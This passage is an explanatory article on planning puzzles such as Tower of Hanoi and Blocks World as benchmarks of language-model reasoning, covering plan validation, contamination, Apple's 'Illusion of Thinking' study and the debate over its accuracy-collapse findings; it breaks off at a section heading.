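# Planning puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World as tests of reasoning in language models

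## What a planning puzzle is and how an answer is checked

In a planning puzzle, a solver has to find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of objects into another. The best-known examples are Tower of Hanoi, which uses disks and pegs, and Blocks World, which uses stacks of blocks. Computer scientists have used such puzzles to study planning programs since the early 1970s. Since about 2022, they have also used them to test whether language models can reason through a problem in which each step depends on the ones before.

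A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text, often a fragment of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long working text before its final answer. In that text it may try an approach, find a fault in it and start again. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In the tests described here, a model usually can't run a program or look at a board. It gets a description of the puzzle and must write down the whole list of moves.

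A state is the full arrangement of a puzzle at one moment, such as which disks are on which peg. A move turns one state into another, and the rules determine which moves are legal in each state. The goal is the condition that the last state has to meet. It can specify the whole arrangement or only part of it, such as "the orange block is on the red block". A plan is a sequence of moves that leads from the starting state to the goal, and the solution length is the number of moves in the shortest plan. In these puzzles, the solver knows the entire starting state, and a given move always has the same result.

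### Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and a number of disks of different sizes. At the start, all the disks are stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole tower to another peg. The player moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

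*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, numbers the pegs 0, 1 and 2 and the disks from 1 (smallest) upwards. The model must write each move as the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The study's prompt includes this solution for three disks. The last three columns list each peg's disks from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
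|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

A simulator is a program that goes through such a list one move at a time. Apple's simulator tracks the current state and checks four things before each move: that the peg numbers are between 0 and 2, that the source peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top of that peg, and that the disk will not land on a smaller one. If all four are true, it makes the move and reads the next one. After the seventh move above, it compares the state with the goal and accepts the plan because they match.

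If the second move instead sends disk 2 to peg 2, where disk 1 already is, the size check fails and the simulator stops at move 2. If the second move stays the same but the third sends disk 1 back to peg 0, that move is legal and the simulator continues. But disk 1 now lies on top of disk 3, so when move 4 calls for disk 3, the simulator stops, one move after the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues record the first illegal move of every failed answer. That move can come well after the solution went wrong, because a solver can make many legal moves without getting closer to the goal.

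An answer can also fail without any illegal move. If the answer leaves out move 7, every other move is still legal, but disk 1 ends up on the wrong peg. Both kinds of failure are scored the same, and there is no partial credit, so an answer with one bad move in a thousand counts the same as one that goes wrong at the start.

How long does the list have to be? Think about the largest disk. It has to move at some point, and when it does, nothing can lie on top of it and the peg it moves to must be empty, because any disk there would be smaller. So all the other disks must be on the third peg. That gives a recipe for N disks: move the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, then move the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. Write T(N) for the number of moves this takes. Then

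T(1) = 1 and T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1.

Adding 1 to both sides of the second equation gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1). T(N) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with each added disk, so it equals 2^N, and T(N) = 2^N − 1.

No method takes fewer moves than this recipe. Benditkis and Safro point out in *Generalizations of the Hanoi Towers Problem* that any solution must gather the N − 1 smaller disks on one peg before the largest disk can move, and must transfer them again after its last move. Every solution therefore takes at least twice the minimum number of moves for N − 1 disks, plus one, which is exactly the number the recipe takes.

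| Disks (N) | Fewest moves (2^N − 1) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The list of moves roughly doubles in length with each added disk, but each choice stays easy. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Someone who knows this pattern can solve the puzzle without planning ahead, as long as they keep accurate track of the disks. A large Tower of Hanoi puzzle therefore tests the ability to carry out a long procedure at least as much as the ability to find a plan.

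### Blocks World

In Blocks World, blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand rearranges them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the rules in plain English. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. There are four actions: "pick-up" takes a block from the table, "unstack" takes one off another block, "put-down" places the held block on the table, and "stack" places it on another clear block.

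A Blocks World puzzle might start with block C on block A and block B by itself on the table. The goal is a single stack with A on B and B on C. Three moves are enough. Each move consists of two actions, lifting a block and setting it down, so the plan has six actions.

| Move | Actions | Stacks afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A C, and B |
| C to the table | (unstack C A), (put-down C) | A, and B, and C |
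| B onto C | (pick-up B), (stack B C) | A, and C B |
| A onto B | (pick-up A), (stack A B) | C B A |

The computer scientist Gerald Sussman used this problem to expose a weakness in the planning programs of the early 1970s, many of which split a goal into parts and achieved them one at a time. The goal here has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C". A solver that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and A onto B. The hand cannot lift B while A is on it, so the solver has to take A off again, move B onto C and put A back, for a total of five moves instead of three. A solver that starts with "B on C" can move B at once, but this leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. The solver must then take the stack apart to reach A, and again needs five moves in all. The three-move plan switches between the two parts. It clears A, which "A on B" requires, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

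Studies use different versions of Blocks World. Shojaee and colleagues replace the open table with three numbered stacks and count lifting and placing a block as one move. In their four-block puzzle, the first stack starts with B on A, the second with D on C, and the third empty. The goal is a single stack in the first position, with D, B, C, A from bottom to top. On an open table, this would take four moves (D to the table, then B, C and A on top in turn). With only three stacks, the shortest plan takes seven, because A and B must first leave the first stack and only the other two can hold them. Block and move counts from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

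### PDDL and the validator VAL

Apple's researchers wrote a separate simulator for each puzzle. Planning researchers have a more general arrangement. In 1998 they adopted a common notation for planning tasks, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL, which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give to language models directly. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects and lists the starting state and the goal. A state is simply a set of facts that are true. For the three-block example the core of the task file looks like this:

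```
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. This is "put-down", where `?ob` stands for any block:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
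               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The English words in these lines don't affect how a program treats the puzzle. "Holding" could be a string of random letters, and PlanBench includes versions with such replacements, a technique called obfuscation. The same two files can be given to a classical planner, a search program that solves tasks written in PDDL.

The standard checker for PDDL plans is VAL. It grew out of the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing planners (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). In its simplest use, VAL starts from the initial facts and takes the actions in order. It tests whether each action's preconditions hold, and if they do, it deletes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action can be executed in turn and the final state satisfies the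 goal. Apple's simulators work on the same principle, but VAL reads the rules from the domain file, so it needs no new program for a new puzzle.

If "(put-down C)" is removed from the six actions above, VAL will reject the plan. The hand is still holding C after "(unstack C A)", so "(arm-empty)" is false when "(pick-up B)" is due. By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With further options, it identifies the failed action and the missing condition, here that the arm must be empty, but not which action would empty it. Howey and colleagues intended this advice to help human planners, including people working on operations for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, correct a plan and submit it again.

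A language model's answer has to be converted before it can be checked, because the model produces text and VAL needs a bare list of actions. In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues ask for one action per line and an end marker, and a program then turns "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block" into "(unstack yellow orange)". If the program cannot find a plan in the response, the response counts as wrong. In the Apple tests, Shojaee and colleagues also extract the moves automatically, but they filter out responses that ignore the requested format before analysing the rest. The two success rates therefore don't measure quite the same thing, since frequent formatting errors lower a model's score in PlanBench but may not in the Apple tests.

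Either way, the check tests only the plan, so a correct plan passes whether the model worked it out or remembered it from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues also run the candidate solutions in a model's working text through the simulator. This shows when a correct plan first appeared, but not where it came from.

### Any plan or a shortest plan

Satisficing planning means finding any valid plan. Optimal planning means finding a shortest plan or, where actions have different costs, one with the lowest total cost. In the faulty Tower of Hanoi answer from earlier, the third move sent disk 1 to peg 0 instead of peg 1. If the solver corrects this at once by moving disk 1 to peg 1 and then finishes as before, the plan is valid but not optimal, because it takes eight moves and the shortest plan takes seven.

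PlanBench gives an example from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The red block stood on the blue one and the yellow on the orange, and the goal was to have the orange block on the red. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, needlessly moved the red block there too, and then put the orange block on the red. Its plan passed the check with six actions, although four would have been enough. PlanBench has a separate test for optimal plans, which this plan would fail.

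Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measure the waste as the number of extra steps divided by the fewest steps possible. The waste is 50 percent for GPT-4's plan and about 14 percent for the eight-move Hanoi plan. Using this measure requires knowing the minimum number of steps. Tower of Hanoi has a formula for it, but no comparably simple formula covers every case in Blocks World. Bohnet and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests by allowing only one goal block per starting tower, with the lowest goal block already on the table. The minimum is then two actions for every block that has to come off a goal block, plus two for each goal block after the first.

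In Blocks World, finding a shortest plan is generally much harder than finding any plan. If the table has room for every block, anyone can solve the puzzle by taking every stack apart and building the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding a shortest plan requires working out which blocks can go straight to their final positions without first being put on the table. LAMA, a classical planner often used as a baseline, gives up the guarantee of a shortest plan in exchange for speed. A planner that uses A* search with a suitable estimate of the number of moves remaining guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes.

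Most planning tests for language models are satisficing, meaning that they accept any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists. Descriptions of the tests can be misleading, however. Shojaee and colleagues describe Blocks World as a search for the minimum number of moves, but their simulator accepts any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

### Puzzle size, and two more puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, that an experimenter can increase without changing the rules. N is the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi and the number of blocks in Blocks World. The Blocks World tasks in use have grown from at most five blocks in PlanBench to as many as 477 in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The Apple study uses two further puzzles.

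In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat. The boat holds two people when N is 2 or 3 and three people when N is larger, and it cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there.

Checker Jumping is played on a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The aim is to swap the two colours. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty square next to it or by jumping over one checker of the other colour into the empty square. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

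The last formula can be verified by counting jumps and slides. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and it can do so only by a jump, so there are N^2 jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Jumps cover two squares each, or 2N^2 in total, and the remaining 2N squares take one slide each. The total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1. Since no checker can move backward, every valid plan has this length, so satisficing and optimal planning are equivalent in this puzzle.

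| Puzzle | What N counts | How the solution length grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | doubles with each disk | N = 8: 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | with the square of N | N = 4: 24 moves |
| River Crossing | actor and agent pairs | roughly in proportion to N | N = 3: 11 moves |
| Blocks World (Apple's three stacks) | blocks | roughly in proportion to N | N = 4: 7 moves |

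Some puzzles have harder moves than others, so the last column shouldn't be used to rank them. A move in River Crossing requires choosing among several groups of passengers, most of them unsafe, while a move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle, both for this reason and because a model may have seen far more of one puzzle than another in training.

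Researchers disagree about what a model's results on these puzzles show. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple consider the puzzles good for studying reasoning because answers can be checked exactly and the puzzle size can be adjusted. They report that every reasoning model they tested in 2025 fell to near-zero success beyond some size. Some critics attribute much of that failure to the test, which requires very long written answers without a single error and does not let the model write and run a program. Another objection is that puzzles with complete rules and perfect information are unlike most practical work, and that developers can train models on them until the leading ones all score too high for the test to separate them. Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning. Results have changed quickly, and in 2026 Corrêa and colleagues found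 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planners they tried, on a benchmark that includes Blocks World.

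## The case for puzzles as tests of reasoning

Most tests of reasoning show only whether a model's final answer is right. The model may have worked the answer out, tried possibilities until one fitted, or seen the problem during training. Researchers who favour planning puzzles argue that they make these explanations easier to tell apart. A program can check every step of a solution, experimenters can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, new instances are easy to generate, and the solver needs no knowledge beyond the stated rules.

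### Checking without a judge

Grading mathematics takes far more work than grading puzzles. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models problems from recent mathematics competitions. For contests that ask for a final answer, such as a number or a formula, they wrote a program that converts each answer into a standard form and compares it with the correct one. A second language model also judged whether the two matched, and the researchers checked every disagreement by hand. They considered automatic grading inadequate for proofs, so expert graders drew up a marking scheme and two of them marked each proof independently. They graded six models this way on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

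A simulator can check a puzzle plan with the same result every time, and it can find the first illegal move in a list of a thousand. Corrêa and colleagues value planning tasks in general for the same reason. Computers can also check mathematical proofs if the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean. But as Balunovic and colleagues point out, the result then also depends on how well the model writes code in that language. A model needs no comparable skill to list disk moves.

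### Size, new instances and stated rules

A hard exam question usually differs from an easy one in several ways. It may come from another branch of mathematics or depend on an obscure theorem, so when a model fails, it is difficult to know why. In Tower of Hanoi, going from five disks to eight raises the length of the shortest solution from 31 moves to 255 without changing the rules or the method. An experimenter can therefore add one disk at a time and find the number at which a model starts to fail.

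Larger puzzles also help distinguish a general method from memorised answers. The recursive method for Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, so a model that solves the puzzle with four disks but fails with eight either lacks the method or can't carry it out reliably. A test with only four disks would miss this failure.

Adjustable size may also delay saturation, the point at which leading models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Balunovic and colleagues left out one well-known contest, Kangaroo, because models had already saturated it. They expected models to saturate the final-answer contests they included as well, possibly as early as 2026. They will then have to find or design harder contests, whereas a puzzle designer can make Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks.

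Good contest problems are also scarce. MathArena drew 162 problems from seven competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a private collection of very hard questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. A program can generate new puzzles on demand, which helps avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *BeyondBench* on this idea. Their program generates problems at test time for 44 kinds of task, including Tower of Hanoi. By their count, each task has more than 10^15 possible instances, so even if a training corpus held 10^12 problems, the chance that it included the exact test instance would be below one in a thousand.

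For Tower of Hanoi, they vary the number of disks from 3 to 12, the letters that name the pegs and the starting arrangement. They put the total number of puzzles above 10^18, but those choices alone give fewer. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order on each peg, so 12 disks have 3^12 = 531,441 legal arrangements. There are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to name the pegs with different letters. Together, these give about 8 billion puzzles with 12 disks, or about 4 × 10^15 if the goal varies as well. Many of these puzzles differ only in the names of the pegs, which don't affect the method.

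Srivastava and colleagues limit their claim to exact instances. They count a general strategy learned from similar puzzles as the ability they want to measure. Corrêa and colleagues add variety as a further safeguard, with 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains (kinds of task with their own objects and actions, such as stacking blocks or operating a lift). In their view, good results across such different domains suggest reasoning more than memory.

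This argument is weaker for the classic puzzles in their standard form. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Apple's study used the standard form, and its other three puzzles also had one fixed start and goal at each size. Because the study could not generate a new instance of the same size, it relied on puzzle size to guard against memorised answers.

The last argument for puzzles is that the prompt states every rule, so a solver who has never heard of Tower of Hanoi has all the information needed to solve it. Some mathematics tests, by contrast, require research-level background, and a model may fail them because it lacks a fact. A model that has seen thousands of worked solutions to a puzzle still has an advantage, however.

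### Models and students on AIME 2024 and 2025

Supporters of puzzles often illustrate contamination with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high-school students in the United States. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The organisers offered two versions a year, for a total of 30 problems. The 2024 set became a popular test for reasoning models.

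Students did somewhat better in 2025 than in 2024. Their mean scores on the two versions of the exam were 5.89 and 5.45 points out of 15 in 2024, and 6.16 and 6.24 in 2025. If the 2025 exam was easier, models should also have improved, but Shojaee and colleagues found that models scored lower that year. They suggested contamination as a possible reason, because the 2024 problems had been online longer and were more likely to be in the training data.

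This comparison is only suggestive, because different students sit the exam each year and what is easy for them may not be easy for a model. Balunovic and colleagues made a more careful comparison. For many ranks among human contestants, they looked up the score that earned that rank in each year. These scores form a line that corrects for the difference in difficulty, and a model without prior exposure should fall close to it. Many models scored above the line on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 percent, and QwQ-Preview-32B was about 40 percent above it.

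The researchers repeated the comparison with a less prominent contest, HMMT, and found a much smaller gap. This supports contamination as the explanation, because a general difference between humans and models should have appeared in both contests. But contamination did not account for most of the models' ability, since Balunovic and colleagues also reported that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to new ones.

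Even problems from new contests can resemble something in the training data. The same researchers searched for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easier problems and did not change the overall results.

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues cited these concerns as their reason for using puzzles. They published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025 and revised it in November, partly in response to critics. The study covers Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World.

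To find out what a long working text adds, the researchers compared models in pairs. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without such a text, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They chose these pairs because the working text was available to read. They included OpenAI's o3-mini in the comparisons that did not require reading it.

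These results all come from models of early 2025 or slightly before, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable.

Each model answered 25 times at each size of each puzzle. That is enough to detect a steep fall in accuracy but not to measure a low success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail all 25 attempts in about 7 percent of experiments. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, and no model could run a program.

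### Where the models failed

The results for the pairs differed across three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did better than the reasoning models. At medium sizes, the reasoning models did better, helped by their long working text. At large sizes, both kinds fell to near-zero success, which the researchers call accuracy collapse.

In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the shortest solutions take 127 and 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its working text was almost perfect at five disks. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2 percent of its attempts at eight disks but collapsed at nine. The models collapsed much later in Blocks World, at around 30 blocks, and much earlier in Checker Jumping and River Crossing.

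As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more working text. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, even though the puzzles were harder and most of the token budget remained. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move, so an eight-disk answer needs roughly 3,000 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 leaves plenty of room for working.

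Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shorter texts as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. But the token counts can't show why a text ended early, because a model that stopped listing moves and described a general method instead would also write less.

Supplying the solution method made no clear difference. The researchers added the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising because following a known procedure should take much less work than finding one.

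One possible explanation is that the models already knew this famous procedure, so the prompt added nothing new. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they considered less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But while the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode generates the correct moves directly, the Checker Jumping pseudocode tries each possible move in turn and goes back when stuck. With two checkers on each side, it reaches its first dead end after two moves. A model that follows it still has to do most of the searching, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out prescribed steps.

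The table gives the approximate position of the first illegal move in failed answers. The positions for 10 and 12 disks and for River Crossing come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its working text.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | around move 40 to 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | after move 100 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | before move 50 |
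| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | around move 4 |

The shortest solutions for 10 and 12 disks begin with the same 1,023 moves. The 12-disk solution starts by moving the top 11 disks to the spare peg, which in turn starts by moving the top 10 to the target peg. Those first moves are the full solution to the 10-disk puzzle. Claude made more than 100 of them correctly with 10 disks but went wrong within the first 50 with 12. A solver that applied one procedure consistently should get about equally far in both cases. Chance may account for part of the gap, since random slips can occur earlier in one answer than in another, but Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign that the models applied what they had learned inconsistently.

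Solution length alone does not easily explain why models fail at River Crossing. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three actors and three agents, which takes 11. Each River Crossing move offers more options, but Shojaee and colleagues argue that there are still far fewer possible 11-move attempts than possible attempts at the 255-move Hanoi puzzle, where the models also begin to fail.

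"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that the web may contain few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models it tested may rarely have seen them in training. If so, a model can have an advantage on a puzzle it has seen before, even when the prompt states all the rules.

### Solutions inside the working text

So that the working text could be checked too, Shojaee and colleagues told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. A program then searched the working text for lists in the requested format or a similar one, removed comments and discarded anything that was not a usable list.

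The program recorded each list's position as a share of the whole text, which made texts of different lengths comparable. The simulator then marked each list as correct or reported its first failed move. If a model wrote the same list more than once, only the first occurrence counted. The main analysis used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In Tower of Hanoi, the position of correct solutions in Claude's reasoning changed with the number of disks. With one to four disks, Claude often found the correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, wrong solutions tended to come first and correct ones later, so the extra text was useful. With eight or more, hardly any correct solutions appeared at any point. This rules out the possibility that the collapse happened because Claude found a correct plan and then miscopied it into the final answer.

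The pattern on small puzzles partly results from how the researchers counted solutions. In one two-disk example, Claude found the three-move solution immediately and then repeated it six times, but the researchers' rule excluded repeats. Tower of Hanoi has only one shortest solution, so once a model has written it down, any later list that counts is either wrong or longer than necessary. The share of correct solutions will therefore tend to fall even if the model's answer never changes. The example does support the complaint about wasted effort, because repeating a three-move solution six times achieves very little.

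The working text also contained errors in applying the rules. In a River Crossing example with two actors and two agents, Claude sent the first actor across with their agent and brought the agent back. This was legal because the second actor was on the starting bank with both agents, but Claude rejected the position on the grounds that the second actor was there without their own agent. Later it tried the same two moves again, accepted them, and sent the second actor across with their agent. This broke the rules, because the first actor was now with the second agent and without their own. Claude missed the violation and submitted the plan as its final answer.

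Claude did not need to search for a solution in this case, because the prompt illustrated the answer format with a valid five-move solution to the same two-pair puzzle. Scoring only the final answer would have recorded one more failure. Because the researchers had the working text and a way to check each position, they could see that Claude had trouble deciding whether a position was legal. A single example can't show how common this was, but it suggests that some of the failures on River Crossing had little to do with long answers.

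### From collapse to a barrier

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond certain sizes, even though they had been trained to review their own work. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They were particularly concerned that the models' working text shrank and that supplying an algorithm did not help.

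The experiments are good evidence that these models became unreliable on these puzzles when they had to write every move themselves. It is a larger claim that the whole approach faces a barrier, because that implies later models of the same general kind would also get stuck. Later results are evidence against this. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 new planning tasks without tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20, its successor GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. GPT-5 also wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Tower of Hanoi was not among the eight domains, so these results don't show where performance on it now collapses, but they make a general limit at a few hundred moves unlikely.

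The public debate began long before those results. In *Advanced AI suffers 'accuracy collapse' with complex problems*, Dan Milmo (2025) reported in the Guardian that Apple researchers had found "fundamental limitations" in the most advanced models. He presented the study as a reason to doubt the industry's race to build more powerful systems, with less emphasis on the study's own qualifier, "may".

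In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and long-standing critic of language models, went further, arguing from the Apple study that these models are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Since 1998 he has held that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, generalise well within the range of their training data but break down outside it, and he saw the study as new support for that view. He pointed out that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi in less than 80 percent of attempts and the eight-disk version almost never, although Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957.

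Marcus also admitted that the argument has a weakness, because many people fail with eight disks too. He answered that we build computers to be more reliable than people, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a calculator's reliability. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple study's two lead researchers, told him that comparing models with humans was not their point. The researchers based their criticism on the models' working text and on the models' failure to benefit from a supplied algorithm.

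Gary Marcus also warned that success on an easy test may mislead a company about harder cases, because a model that solves Tower of Hanoi with four disks can give the impression that it has found a general solution when it hasn't. This follows quite directly from the results for early 2025. His conclusion about AGI requires the further assumption that writing out a long solution by hand is a good proxy for the abilities AGI would need. A short program solves Tower of Hanoi at any size, and a model that can write and run one doesn't have to list the moves itself. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus counted such solutions in favour of his own view, because he has long wanted systems that combine neural networks with conventional programs.

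Marcus's first essay reached more than 150,000 readers, a record for his newsletter, and the Guardian published an adaptation. In a further post, *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he maintained that the study still looked basically correct and that the central problem was generalisation beyond the training data.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the study had received far more attention than it deserved, and that its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. He cared whether the models were useful to someone who understood their limits, not whether they would lead to AGI. He found them useful whether or not they could solve Tower of Hanoi, and he expected more from them in combination with tools. Marcus replied that their usefulness did not stop him from disputing claims that AGI was imminent.

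## The objection that the failures come from the test

A simulator can show the move at which an answer fails, but not why it fails. If a puzzle has no solution, or the full list of moves doesn't fit within the token limit, every answer fails, and the score looks the same as that of a model that reasons badly. Critics raised this objection within days of the Apple study's release in June 2025. They blamed the accuracy collapse on the length of the required answers, on unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, and on the requirement to list the moves when a short program would have been enough.

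*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply, makes all of these charges. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, and Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen had Claude write the text as a joke, errors included, and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, reproduces part of Lawsen's account. In it, Lawsen says a researcher told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality. Readers could not tell what he had "intended as obvious satire" from serious work, and he realised he had "messed up".

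Marcus dismissed the reply as an "error-ridden joke", but Kellogg thought it had found real problems. The reply's origin as a joke isn't enough to dismiss its objections, because other critics made several of them seriously. The most thorough was Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who reran part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). He called the joke paper "also quite sloppy" and found further mistakes in it, including a claim that Blocks World belongs to a harder class of computational problems than it does.

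### Does the answer fit?

Opus and Lawsen calculated that large Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' output limits. They assumed five tokens per move and supposed that a model had to write out the whole sequence again at each step. For N disks, that comes to about

5 × (2^N − 1)^2 tokens.

The output limits were 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and 100,000 for o3-mini. From these limits, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" estimates that the largest solvable Tower of Hanoi puzzle has seven or eight disks, which is about where Apple saw accuracy collapse.

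The match is a coincidence that results from bad arithmetic. Apple's prompt asks for the complete list of moves in the final answer and whenever the model explores a possible solution, but not after every move, so there is no reason to square the number of moves. The formula also doesn't give a limit of seven or eight disks. Seven disks take 127 moves, and 5 × 127^2 is 80,645 tokens, which is already over the 64,000 limit. Eight disks would need 325,125 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts.

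Counting each move once is more realistic. At about ten tokens per move, slightly fewer than the 12 that Srivastava and colleagues estimate, this gives very different numbers.

| Disks (N) | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

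A correct answer for 13 or more disks doesn't fit within 64,000 tokens, the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so neither model could have scored above zero on those puzzles. The limit for o3-mini was 100,000 tokens, which is enough for the 13-disk list of moves but not for the 14-disk list, which takes about 164,000. Twelve disks are borderline for the models with the lower limit, because the limit covers the working text as well as the final answer. A model that wrote the list once in each place would need 81,900 tokens and run out. The original study went up to 20 disks, so its largest puzzles did not measure reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised version because of this concern.

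However, the collapse starts much lower, at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error in an eight-disk answer typically comes around move 40 of 255. At ten tokens per move, that is about 400 tokens into the list, so the model has not run out of space when it makes the error.

Another experiment controlled for answer length. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the Hanoi moves in short batches, and it still failed with about eight or more disks.

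### Models that stop early

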